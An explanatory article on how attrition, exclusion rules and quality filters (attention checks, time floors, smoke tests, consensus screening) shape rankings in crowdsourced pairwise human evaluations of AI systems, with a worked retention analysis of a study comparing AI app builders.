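# Attrition and quality filters in crowdsourced human evaluations of AI systems

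## How raters and comparisons enter and leave a study

Crowdsourced human evaluation ranks AI systems by asking many people which outputs they prefer. It usually relies on pairwise comparisons, in which a rater, also called a participant, looks at two outputs made from the same request. The rater usually doesn't know which system made which, and picks the better one or, if the study allows it, declares a tie. Researchers use this method when there is no answer key, for instance to find out whether a chatbot's reply is helpful or a generated web page is pleasant to use.

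Some of these evaluations use volunteers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the Chatbot Arena website, where any visitor can vote between two chatbots, had gathered 243,329 votes from 90,051 users by January 2024. Other evaluations use paid raters, typically recruited through a panel, which is a company that offers paid tasks to a pool of registered people. Panels let researchers choose who takes part, but some raters will click anything to get paid, so analysts discard part of the data they collect, and sometimes most of it.

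### One rater's path

Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt to Product*, compared three services (Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio) that each build a working web application from a written description. They recruited raters through the CINT Exchange survey platform and did not require a technical background.

After agreeing to take part, a rater in this study completes a short tutorial, which teaches the layout and rating scale through a mock comparison of two placeholder websites. The rater then opens app A alone, tries a small task in it, such as adding a medicine to a pill reminder for nine in the morning, and rates how clear the app was and how easy the task was. The rater does the same in app B. Both apps then appear side by side, and the rater is asked which looks better, which design suits the task, which was easier to use and which they trust more. The rater answers each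 of these questions on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. This completes one comparison, and the rater can start more pairs until the 15 minutes run out.

On Prolific, a panel that many AI researchers use, the researcher has 21 days to approve or reject each submission and pays the rater by approving it, according to Prolific's help pages. The analyst usually waits until after this step to apply filters, the rules that decide which raters and answers stay in the data. Ortiz and colleagues began with 828 participants and kept 205.

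Other studies arrange the work differently. For the HUMAINE leaderboard, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) had each rater hold one conversation of at least three turns with two chatbots at once before judging them. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that write answers from retrieved documents, and gave raters questionnaires of 15 pairs at $5.50 per questionnaire.

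### Four places where data go missing

The first losses occur before a study opens. Sinha (2025), in *Prolific in 2025*, reports that applicants to Prolific's panel face more than 50 identity and behaviour checks and that 55% pass. Researchers then add their own conditions. Gienapp and colleagues admitted only people with English as their primary language, an approval rate above 99% and at least 500 completed tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) required an approval rate of at least 80% and a desktop or laptop computer. It also excluded people in Italy and Germany because several links did not work there, a reason unrelated to how carefully they would answer.

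Published counts usually start after initial screening, so a low exclusion rate is poor evidence that a sample is unselected. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* drew on a pool of pre-qualified "AI taskers" and later excluded 4 of 424 participants. Ortiz and colleagues let nearly anyone in and kept about a quarter. The two studies also differed in their tasks and filters, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of screening.

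Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, define attrition as leaving a study before completing it and getting paid. Attrition can be very large. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that 355 of 681 online workers abandoned a task that involved judging the truth of statements. Of those 355, 184 left straight after the opening questionnaire, before judging anything. According to Prolific's *Understanding your submission status*, raters who withdraw or run out of time aren't paid, but they get no mark against their account.

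This loss is also invisible in the final count of raters. When a rater withdraws from a Prolific study, the place immediately reopens for someone else, so a researcher who requests 200 raters ends up with 200 whether 10 or 300 people left along the way.

Exclusion is the researchers' own doing: they remove raters, or some of their answers, under a stated rule. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025), a study of messages that counter stereotypes, gives a count clean enough to show both losses:

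| Stage | Raters lost | Raters left |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted the study | – | 1,402 |
| Quit before the end (attrition) | 106 | 1,296 |
| Failed an attention question (exclusion) | 6 | 1,290 |
| Got two or more questions about the reading wrong (exclusion) | 20 | 1,270 |
| Answered a timed test too fast (exclusion) | 23 | 1,247 |

Of the raters who started, 7.6% quit before finishing, and 3.8% of those who finished were excluded. Attrition and exclusion should be kept separate because they point to different faults. Heavy attrition suggests a broken page, a dull task or poor pay, while heavy exclusion suggests careless raters or a badly chosen rule. The distinction also matters for analysis, because an analyst can restore excluded raters' answers from the file and rerun the ranking, but can't recover answers that quitters never gave.

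Study records don't always separate attrition from exclusion, so it is more useful to classify a rater's exit by who made the decision than by its recorded status. Prolific allows a researcher to ask a rater to withdraw a submission instead of rejecting it, and then records the researcher's decision under the same status as a voluntary exit. In the truth-judging task, 126 workers lost their place midway because they kept failing quality checks, which is exclusion even though they never finished. Ortiz and colleagues removed everyone who spent less than 12.5 minutes on the survey because they reasoned that these people had probably given up, so their exclusion rule also covered attrition.

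The remaining losses are single comparisons. Even a diligent rater may produce a comparison that nobody can use, because a question went unanswered or an output failed to load. Ortiz and colleagues dropped incomplete comparisons and then analysed preferences only where both apps had appeared on screen, which left 1,071 of 1,986 comparisons. Requiring both apps to appear is reasonable, since nobody can judge the look of a blank page. But an app that never loads is surely the worse product, and this rule excludes the comparison instead of counting it as a loss, so the resulting scores describe only the apps that worked.

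### From comparisons to scores

The simplest summary of the remaining comparisons is the win rate, the share of a system's comparisons that it wins. Its two weaknesses are that it depends on how ties are treated and on which opponents the system happened to be compared with.

The Bradley-Terry model deals with the opponents. It gives every system *i* a single score *u* and assumes that the chance of one system beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

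$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}}$$

Suppose three invented systems, A, B and C, have strengths (the values of $e^{u}$) of 4, 2 and 1. By the formula, A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and A beats C four times in five. If B meets A 90 times and C 30 times, it wins 30 and 20 of those comparisons, for a win rate of 42% (50 out of 120). If it instead meets A 30 times and C 90 times, it wins 10 and 60, and its win rate rises to 58%, though its strength is unchanged. A Bradley-Terry fit gives B the same score relative to A and C both times. Filtering can therefore change a system's win rate, because removing raters can alter how often each pair of systems meets.

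In practice, the analyst starts with the wins and losses, and software searches for the scores that make those results most probable. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so the analyst has to fix the scale, for example by making the scores sum to zero. An overall ranking also requires a chain of comparisons linking all the systems, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, and heavy filtering can break that chain.

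Ortiz and colleagues report both measures for their three services. For overall ease of use they found:

| System | Win rate | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| Firebase Studio | 42.5% | 0.135 |
| Bolt | 31.7% | −0.002 |
| Replit | 26.0% | −0.134 |

The gap between Firebase Studio and Replit is 0.269, which the formula converts to a 57% chance that Firebase Studio wins a direct comparison. Even the leader wins less than half the time because a tie counts as a win for neither side. Every decisive comparison produces one winner, and the wins implied by these rates add up to only about 708 of the 1,071 comparisons, so roughly a third must have ended in "no preference".

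The plain Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties. Chatbot Arena counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) does the same by entering each tie once as a win and once as a loss, each with half the weight of a decisive vote. Petrova and colleagues used Davidson's extension of the model, which gives ties their own probability, highest when the two systems are evenly matched. The choice of method can matter a good deal because ties can be common. In Petrova and colleagues' data, 10% of the verdicts on the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety.

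Giving each system a single score is a strong simplification. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. Correcting for such effects barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so single scores look more reliable for ranking systems than for estimating the odds that one beats another.

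### Two sample sizes

In a crowdsourced evaluation, the number of raters matters as well as the number of comparisons. If a thousand comparisons come from ten people, one person's dislike of dark backgrounds may affect a hundred of them. With five hundred people, each would contribute only two comparisons on average. The standard theory that Fang and colleagues review assumes that outcomes are independent once the pairs are fixed, and repeated answers from one person make that assumption less plausible.

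How unequally raters contribute depends largely on who sets the workload. Gienapp and colleagues used questionnaires of fixed length, and their 420 raters judged an average of 16 pairs each, with a range of 11 to 46. The spread is wider when people can stop whenever they like. In *3D Arena*, Ebert (2025) counted 123,243 votes from 8,096 users of a public site for comparing computer-generated 3D objects, with a mean of 15.2 votes per user and a median of 8. The 3.7% of users who cast more than 50 votes, about 300 people, must have supplied at least 12% of the total, while the 61.6% who cast ten or fewer supplied at most 40%. Ebert interprets the distribution as broad engagement without a handful of "super voters", which seems fair, though the light voters' share of the votes is still much smaller than their share of the users.

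In a timed session like that of Ortiz and colleagues, fast raters have the most influence. Speed alone does not distinguish the practised raters among them from the careless ones.

An analyst can check whether the inequality matters by giving every rater the same total weight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated one of its summary measures per pair and per annotator, and the results differed by less than one point in every category. This is reassuring only for that dataset. The check also requires knowing who cast each vote, and people outside the platform sometimes don't have that information. The Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) don't identify voters, so the analysis had to treat each vote as a separate user.

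### Whose preferences count

Filters exist to remove careless answers, but the people who leave a study or fail a filter may prefer different things from those who stay. If carelessness were unrelated to preference, removing random clicks would make the ranking more precise without changing what it measures.

Zhou and Fishbach showed how badly dropout can mislead. Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* recounts one of their experiments, in which nobody left the control group, but 36% of participants quit when asked to justify their views on gun control, and most of the quitters opposed it. Those who remained looked as though writing had made them more favourable to gun control, but it had not. A pairwise study is less exposed to this error because each rater sees both systems, so a departure removes both sides of the comparison, but departures still change whose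 preferences are counted.

Who the raters are matters to the extent that they disagree. Petrova and colleagues found that, in a field of 28 chatbots, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. One model, Magistral Medium, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55. Older raters also declared more ties, 12.5% against 9.7% in the youngest group. A rule that discards anyone who answers "tie" too often, on the theory that such people aren't trying, would therefore exclude older raters somewhat more often and tilt the leaderboard towards younger raters' preferences, even without using age as a criterion.

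Disagreement among raters does not always change the ranking of models. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the verdicts of experts and ordinary crowdworkers on the same pairs of chatbot answers, using only the 2,885 pairs on which each group agreed internally. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, yet both ranked the six models in the same order. Jha attributes much of that agreement to the wide gaps between the models. If ten models were spread over the same range, the same amount of disagreement would have an 86% chance of changing at least one model's place.

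## Choosing the filters and their order

Filters detect carelessness only indirectly, through signs that often go with it, such as haste, a wrong answer to an easy question or disagreement with other raters. Every filter therefore keeps some careless raters and removes some careful ones.

| Filter | What it detects | What it misses | Careful raters it may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel approval history | People whose past work was often rejected | People who do just enough to get paid | Newcomers to the panel |
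| Qualification test | People who can't do the task or misread it | People who try hard on the test and coast afterwards | People who read an ambiguous test item differently from the researchers |
| Time floor | Rushing | Raters who leave the page open and then click | Fast readers and practised raters |
| Time ceiling | Long distractions | Short lapses of attention | People who opened the page early or had to step away |
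| Limit on comparisons | Racing through pairs | Careless raters who judge only a few pairs | Quick, keen raters |
| Instructed-answer check | Skipping the instructions | Raters who look out for checks and skim the rest | Attentive people who slip once |
| Smoke test | Answering without looking at the outputs | Raters who notice an obvious fault but nothing subtler | People with an unusual but honest reason for the "wrong" choice |
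| Repeated-answer check | Pressing one button throughout, or contradicting oneself | Each form misses what the other catches | People who see little difference between the outputs |
| Consensus-based screening | Answering at random | Careless raters who happen to side with the majority | People with minority tastes |

The filters also differ in how much they depend on a rater's preferences. Time on a page has little to do with whether a rater prefers system A or B, though it may vary with age or reading speed. Consensus-based screening uses only the raters' answers, so it can directly change the ranking and needs a much stronger justification.

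### Approval history and qualification tests

An approval rate is the share of a person's past submissions that the people paying for them accepted. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers, Not Recruitment Platforms*, conclude that a low rate can point to poor work but a high rate doesn't guarantee good work. The busiest workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, also tend to have high rates. A strict threshold therefore over-represents experienced workers, which is a problem in a study of what ordinary people like.

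*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) suggests that filtering by approval history achieves little on its own. To evaluate computer-written summaries, the study admitted only Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. It measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. When 276 such workers scored summaries, alpha was only 0.08.

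The researchers tested workers before giving them the real work. Each worker first studied definitions and examples, then answered six yes-or-no questions about each of three summaries, such as whether it was grammatical and whether it was faithful to the original document. The researchers compared these answers with their own. The last document also contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

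Of 200 workers who took the test, 62 failed this attention check, despite their near-perfect approval rates. Another 112 passed it but made more than one mistake on the summaries. That left 26 workers, or 13%, who could go on to ten longer tasks. Each of these took about five minutes and involved scoring four summaries of one document from 1 to 10 on how well they captured its main points. The count fell task by task:

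| Tasks finished | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers left | 26 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Share of the 26 | 100% | 73% | 69% | 65% | 62% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 54% | 50% | 46% |

Seven of the 14 losses came before the first task, when qualified workers did not take up the offer. The other seven workers left one at a time, whereas a broken page or one unbearable item would probably have made several leave at once.

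(The paper's own survival rates are lower and end at 38.6%. Dividing each step's losses by the number of workers left after the step, instead of the number before it, reproduces every published rate, so this looks like a slip. Since every worker either quit or finished, the plain share of 12 out of 26 is the figure to use.)

The long task also supplied enough data to judge each worker. Zhang and colleagues found that they needed at least eight finished tasks (32 scores) from each worker to distinguish the workers' agreement from random noise. Many pairwise studies collect far fewer answers from each rater.

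Eight of the 12 workers who passed the filters completed a further 30 tasks. They agreed with one another much more than workers who had met only the entry conditions, with an alpha of 0.53 against 0.08. However, on 50 sampled questions, the correlation between their scores and the experts' was only 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65.

That interval is too wide to rule out a correlation between the workers' judgments and the experts'. But GPT-4 showed a clear correlation with the experts on the same questions (0.83, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96), so a similarly strong one for the workers would probably have shown up too. A group of workers can share an interpretation of the task that differs from the one the researchers intended.

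These rates describe Mechanical Turk around 2022 and are not a sound basis for forecasting a new study. The cost findings are probably less dated. Zhang and colleagues paid $514 for the whole recruitment process, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. They also tried letting everyone work and then discarding unreliable answers with a statistical filter. By their accounting, each retained worker then cost $175, compared with $27 for one recruited through the tests, because most of the money went on answers they discarded.

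A test given beforehand can also make the later data look very clean. In *ASR Ensembling for Phoneme Intelligibility Evaluation of Speech Anonymizers*, Ménestrel, Möller and colleagues (2026) required people on Prolific to pass a headphone test before a listening experiment. Of 188 participants, 127 passed and 102 rated at least one batch of recordings. Only three of those 102 failed the trap questions hidden among the real ones. The early filter is easy to defend here because people can't do the task without working headphones.

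### Time and volume

Total completion time is a poor guide to attention. In Cuskley and Sulik's example, a two-hour session may come from someone half-watching television or from someone who opened the page, went away and later answered attentively. In their experience, the second case is common. A limit on total time excludes both raters, so time per answer, measured from when the rater starts, is more useful.

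A minimum time is easier to justify, because nobody can compare two outputs without spending some time on them. Zhang and colleagues estimated the minimum from the length of each document, assuming a reading speed of 130 words per minute. This identified one worker who had passed the qualification test but then submitted most of the ten tasks in less than the estimated reading time. Removing that worker raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45. However, many adults read faster than 130 words per minute, so a strict cutoff at that speed would wrongly remove some of them.

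The researchers tried the same idea on the unscreened workers, keeping only those who had spent longer than the reading time and finished at least three tasks. This left 25 of the 276, and agreement hardly changed. Haste is decent evidence of carelessness, but a rater who took long enough may have spent the time on something else.

Enforcing a minimum response time in the interface is often better than removing people afterwards for answering too fast. *SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro et al., 2026) had people compare AI-generated videos and kept the answer buttons disabled until five seconds after both videos had played in full. This made a later filter for rushing unnecessary, though some participants may still have looked away while the videos played.

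Limits on the number of comparisons per rater serve two purposes, which need different rules. If a rater completes an implausibly high number of pairs in a fixed session, the analyst may suspect clicking without looking and remove all of that person's answers. If the only concern is that a few people will dominate the result, as a few hundred heavy voters could on the 3D Arena site, keeping each person's first comparisons up to a fixed number is enough, and no raters are lost. Researchers can also set the cap in advance, as Ménestrel and colleagues did by allowing at most eight short batches per person.

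### Checks on the answers themselves

An instructed-answer check tells the rater what to choose, for example "select *no preference* here, whatever you think". It shows only whether the rater read that line. People also fail these checks in person. Cuskley and Sulik cite in-person failure rates of 14% to 18% among motivated or supervised participants, and up to 28% among unmotivated ones. They exclude only participants who fail more than one check, because attentive people sometimes make mistakes.

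Suppose, for example, that a study contains three checks, and a careful rater fails each one 5% of the time and a careless rater 60% of the time.

| Rule | Careful raters removed | Careless raters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone who misses one check | 14% | 94% |
| Remove anyone who misses two or more | 0.7% | 65% |

The strict rule catches more careless raters than the lenient one, but because most raters are careful, it also removes many careful ones. If one rater in ten is careless, then out of 1,000 people the strict rule removes about 94 careless raters and 128 careful ones, while the lenient rule removes about 65 careless raters and 7 careful ones. On a panel that has already screened its members, the strict rule can easily do more harm than good.

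A smoke test is a control task with a known right answer, and ideally it requires the same kind of judgement as the real comparisons. In a study of web applications, for example, one app in the pair might be visibly broken. The rater has to look at the outputs to pass, so this is a more relevant test than checking whether the rater follows an instruction. The Video Quality Experts Group, an association of researchers who study how people judge video, suggests a similar check in *Statistical Analysis Methods (SAM)*. Under its proposal, raters would have to identify the best and worst quality correctly during the task, so that poor performers are identified by the end.

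The hard part is finding a pair with only one reasonable choice. If the supposedly bad app is merely plain, the test removes people who like plain apps. Researchers should first try candidate pairs on a few attentive colleagues and drop any pair if someone gives a good reason for the "wrong" answer.

Repeated-answer checks compare a rater's answers with one another, and they come in two forms. The first looks for raters who press the same button over and over. Leotta and colleagues removed anyone who gave a single response ("A", "B" or "Equal") at least 95% of the time across two questions, or at least 67 of the 70 answers in a full session of 35 pairs. Their rule removed two people. If the page shuffles which system appears on the left, an honest rater will almost never choose "A" that often, but could choose "Equal" that often when the systems are very similar. A careful analyst would therefore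 treat long runs of ties more leniently.

The second form shows the same item twice. Thomas, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Action Tell-Tales*, asked people on Mechanical Turk to score 30 AI-generated videos of human movement, including five to test consistency. They removed 39 of the 246 raters because their scores for identical videos varied too much. Repeating items catches random clicking, which the same-button rule misses. But someone who always presses the left button passes a repeated pair unless the two outputs swap sides the second time.

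In a pairwise study, a pair repeated to check raters' consistency should be easy to judge. A careful rater who would choose the first of two close outputs 60% of the time gives the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected from someone choosing at random.

### The dispute over consensus-based screening

Video engineers have long used consensus-based screening in studies where people score clips damaged by compression. *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), an International Telecommunication Union standard known as P.910, has an annex on screening raters by correlation after an experiment. The analyst correlates each rater's scores with the group's, removes the rater with the lowest correlation if it is below a threshold, and repeats the process with the remaining raters. According to Leotta and colleagues,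 the recommended threshold is 0.75 for tests in which people score entertainment clips one at a time.

There is a good case for filtering by agreement with the group when crowdsourcing audio-visual quality ratings. In *Scaling Audio-Visual Quality Assessment Dataset via Crowdsourcing*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in a pilot study that conventional filters missed many unreliable submissions, often ones with scores scattered randomly around the middle of the scale. They therefore kept a submission only if its ranking of the videos correlated above 0.5 with the group's and its scores were reasonably spread out. They kept 38% of ratings in the first stage and 49% in the second, which tested new raters on the same videos. Even in the final stage, which admitted only people who had already qualified, they discarded about a third of the ratings.

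Viola and Janowski tested screening methods on simulated raters, so they knew in advance which ones were giving irrelevant scores. The correlation method in P.910 was better at identifying these raters than the method in BT.500, an older television standard. NTIA's *Subject screening*, a page from a US government telecommunications agency, notes that with real raters, the BT.500 method might discard someone who scores everything higher or lower than others do but agrees on the ranking, though such a rater does no damage to a ranking.

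Leotta and colleagues reject consensus-based screening for preferences. They argue that screening participants by their correlation with the group makes sense when there is an objective truth, such as when a compressed copy looks worse than the uncompressed original. In their study, they asked participants which of two videos was better or more realistic. A person who keeps disagreeing with the majority on such questions may hold a valid minority view, and removing that person biases the result towards the majority.

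For example, suppose that out of 100 attentive raters, 70 prefer system A and 30 prefer system B. If the screen removes half of the minority and none of the majority, A's support rises from 70% to 82% (70 out of 85), even though no rater has changed their mind.

Leotta and colleagues make the stronger argument for preference studies. The simulation doesn't refute their argument, because its designers decided which raters were irrelevant, and nobody knows that in a real preference study. Yang and colleagues' random scorers are a real problem, but smoke tests and repeated pairs can catch many of them without relying on other raters' preferences. A correlation calculated from ten or fifteen judgements is also very noisy, and in many pairwise studies few other raters have seen the same pairs.

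The objection is weaker for more factual questions, where a dissenter is more likely to be wrong. Thomas and colleagues, for example, asked whether a video showed the intended action and whether the movement was physically plausible. The check on identical videos and a further statistical rejection left 193 raters. They then removed anyone whose scores correlated below 0.55 with the average of the others, which left 121 raters for the first question and 141 for the second.

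They chose the cutoff empirically, to balance reliability against the number of people kept, and reported an average correlation between raters of about 0.71. That figure isn't independent evidence of good data, because the filter had removed the people who disagreed. Leotta and colleagues instead reported agreement among the raters they kept, without using it to exclude anyone.

According to VQEG, P.910 also includes a method that estimates each rater's bias and inconsistency together with the quality of the videos, then gives inconsistent raters less weight instead of removing them. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff. If an analyst applied the method to preferences, however, it would still treat some minority tastes as inconsistency, because it too assumes that each item has the same underlying quality for everyone.

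### Warnings during the session

All of these filters except the first two usually act after the rater has finished. The HUMAINE chatbot leaderboard also filtered raters while they were chatting with two systems. An AI model checked their messages and flagged low effort, such as single-word replies, repeated copying and pasting, or jumping between unrelated topics. Flagged raters immediately got constructive feedback and were removed at the third warning. Petrova and colleagues report that this affected less than 1.6% of their sample, or fewer than about 375 of 23,404 people.

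With a warning, a person who started lazily can still produce usable data, and someone who misunderstood the task finds out in time. But warnings also change how people behave. A rater who naturally writes "ok, shorter" may start composing full sentences to satisfy the monitor, and the study then measures how chatbots respond to users who are writing slightly unnaturally. This probably affects terse writers and people working in a second language more than others.

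The gap between HUMAINE's 1.6% and the 75% of raters that Ortiz and colleagues lost can't be attributed to the warnings alone or to the quality of the crowd alone. HUMAINE recruited from Prolific's screened panel, while Ortiz and colleagues let in nearly anyone. The 1.6% also excludes people who gave up on their own, and some people whom a later filter would have removed if the warnings hadn't improved their behaviour.

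The two figures also concern different behaviour. HUMAINE's monitor checked the conversation, so a rater who chatted sensibly and then picked a winner at random would have passed. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in low removal rates. This doesn't cast doubt on the count, but it is another reason not to treat it as a benchmark for other panels.

### Answers written by AI

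Most checks rely on inattentive people making mistakes, so they can fail to catch software that reads every instruction. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent and tested it on a wide range of data-quality checks, including instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. It passed 99.8% of them over 6,000 trials. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, a 2026 study of AI agents on web surveys, found that different models struggled with different aspects of attention checks, so a check that stops one model may not stop another.

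These experiments measure what AI can do and provide little evidence of how often paid raters use it. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for AI-assisted answers in surveys with 250 participants in total. The share ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They found no participants using agents that operate the browser by themselves. Their countermeasures reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data, perhaps because bored participants make little effort even without a chatbot.

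In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowds reported seeing AI-generated ones. Of those 44, 57% excluded such answers and 14% included them without special treatment. The other 56 researchers may have had no AI-generated answers, or may not have checked for them.

Researchers disagree about how alarmed to be. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the threat and conflate distinct risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and they disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study whose answer to that question was "not yet". Two of the study's authors work for Prolific, though an outside specialist in survey integrity called the work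 rigorous.

Older kinds of fraud also persist. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes a global trade in survey-taking and says that an apparent bot is often a person in another country who knows little English and wants the money.

Passing an attention check is now probably only weak evidence that a human answered. Most of the evidence on how common AI use is comes from written answers, where style can reveal it. A click on "A" or "B" has no style, so AI use may be harder to detect in pairwise studies. Consensus-based screening could even make the problem worse, because if many accounts relied on the same model, their answers would be similar and honest people would become the outliers. The choice of panel and its identity checks therefore probably matter more than they used to.

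A blanket ban on AI use would also remove some honest raters. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, distinguish people who use a model for advice or translation from those who hand over the task. A rater who uses a model to translate the instructions but compares the two outputs personally has still done the job. Asking a chatbot which output is better hands over the task, which is a particularly bad failure in a study meant to find out what people think of chatbots.

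### Putting the filters in order

If every filter judges each rater separately against a fixed threshold, the order makes no difference to who is left at the end. It does change the cost, and it changes which filter gets the blame for a rater who would have failed several. Order affects the outcome itself when a filter compares raters with the group, because the group's average depends on who is still in it. A reasonable sequence is:

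1. Apply panel conditions and any qualification test before paying for comparisons.
2. Set aside comparisons that nobody could judge, such as those with missing answers.
3. Apply the time floor and the limit on comparisons.
4. Apply instructed-answer checks and smoke tests.
5. Apply repeated-answer checks.
6. Use consensus-based screening last, and only where the question has a right answer.

The early steps are easy to apply and depend little on which system a rater prefers. They should remove most of the random clicking before the analyst applies a filter based on preferences, so the group average is a fairer standard by then. Many preference studies should stop after the fifth step.

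Researchers should fix the rules and thresholds before they see which system is winning. Zhang and colleagues' statistical filter shows how much the choice of cutoff can change the results. With a cutoff of 0.5, it kept 19% of the workers, and agreement (alpha) was 0.38. At 0.7, it kept 8% and alpha rose to 0.75, but 12 of the 30 tasks had no answers left. An analyst who chose the cutoff afterwards could report either level of agreement and defend it. An analyst ranking systems could similarly stop adjusting the filter once the expected system comes first, perhaps without intending to cheat.

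Researchers still need pilot data to set good thresholds. Cuskley and Sulik advise against guessing how long people will take or timing a different group, so the pilot should use the same panel as the study. Researchers can use the results to set the time floor, find out whether attentive people fail the smoke test, and decide how many failures to allow. They should then write down each rule, its threshold, its position in the sequence, and whether it removes a rater or a single comparison. The final ranking should exclude the pilot answers.

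Unforeseen problems will often arise anyway, such as a smoke test that displayed wrongly on phones. A colleague who can't see which system won each comparison should then decide on any change to the rule, and the researchers should publish the rankings under the original and new rules side by side.

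## Counting what each stage removes and how much precision is left

A retention table lists the raters and comparisons that remain after each filter. Subtracting each row from the one before it gives a rough description of the people each filter removed, even when their answers are unpublished. The same counts also limit how precise the final ranking can be. Ortiz and colleagues published enough counts to do both calculations for their study of app builders.

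### The study and its filters

Ortiz and colleagues wrote 96 prompts describing web applications in six fields, including healthcare, law and education. In September 2025 they had each of the three services build one app per prompt, which gave 288 apps. The ranking reflects the services as they were that month. One of them, Firebase Studio, stopped accepting new workspaces on June 22, 2026 and will shut down on March 22, 2027, according to Google's *Firebase Studio sunset and project migration*.

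The researchers applied two base filters. They kept only raters who spent at least 12.5 minutes in the 15-minute session and dropped anyone who completed 20 or more comparisons.

The limit on comparisons is easy to defend. A rater who does 20 comparisons in 15 minutes has 45 seconds for each, to try the same task in two apps and answer 11 questions. If anything, the limit is lenient, since someone who did 19 comparisons at 47 seconds each would pass.

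The time floor is more doubtful because it selects for persistence at least as much as care. Raters could complete as many comparisons as they chose, so someone who judged three pairs carefully and left after six minutes had done nothing wrong. The floor removes that person along with everyone who gave up in frustration.

The smoke test was the first task after the tutorial, and it was the same for everyone:

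1. The rater saw the front page of Wikipedia as "app A" and had to search for information about Albert Einstein.
2. The rater saw a page that failed to load as "app B" and had to do the same search.
3. The rater saw both pages side by side.

To pass, a rater had to give five answers: that Wikipedia had appeared, that its purpose was at least moderately clear, that the search was at least moderately easy, that the second page had not appeared, and that only A had appeared. The researchers ignored the rater's other answers about these pages.

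Someone clicking at random would pass the test about 3% of the time (½ × ⅗ × ⅗ × ½ × ⅓). But if careful raters give each of the five expected answers 95% of the time, and slips are independent, only 77% of them pass. Some of those who fail may be answering honestly, since a person could find Wikipedia's crowded front page unclear.

Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that a rater could fail the test by misunderstanding the response format. Because the test came first, a rater who was confused for one page and then worked out the format still had every later comparison excluded. A second control task halfway through the session would have distinguished these raters from people who never looked at the pages.

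### Subtracting one stage from the next

The published table gives the counts and the share of raters left. The shares of comparisons follow from the counts. (The paper's main text gives a different recruitment figure, but only these counts follow the raters from stage to stage.)

| Stage | Raters left | Share of original raters | Comparisons left | Share of original comparisons | Comparisons per rater |
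|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 828 | 100% | 4,410 | 100% | 5.3 |
| After the base filters | 404 | 48.8% | 3,751 | 85.1% | 9.3 |
| After the smoke test | 205 | 24.8% | 1,986 | 45.0% | 9.7 |

Subtracting each row from the one above it gives the number of raters lost at that stage. The percentages in the next table use the number remaining just before each filter as the denominator.

| Filter | Raters removed | Share of raters removed | Comparisons removed | Share of comparisons removed | Comparisons per removed rater |
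|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base filters | 424 | 51% | 659 | 15% | 1.6 |
| Smoke test | 199 | 49% | 1,765 | 47% | 8.9 |

The base filters and the smoke test each removed about half of the raters who reached them, but the two groups had done very different amounts of work. Raters removed by the base filters had completed fewer than two comparisons each, while those who failed the smoke test had completed nearly as many as the raters who stayed.

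The first loss therefore resembles attrition, and its cause is probably the pages, the task or the pay. The second loss probably comes from the smoke test or the instructions before it.

The second loss was also avoidable, but only in the sense that the researchers could have checked the smoke test as soon as each rater finished it and ended the session for those who failed. That would have spared 199 people about nine comparisons each. But letting them continue produced 1,765 comparisons that an analyst can still use to find out whether the removed raters preferred different systems. For a first study with an untried smoke test, that information is probably worth the raters' extra time.

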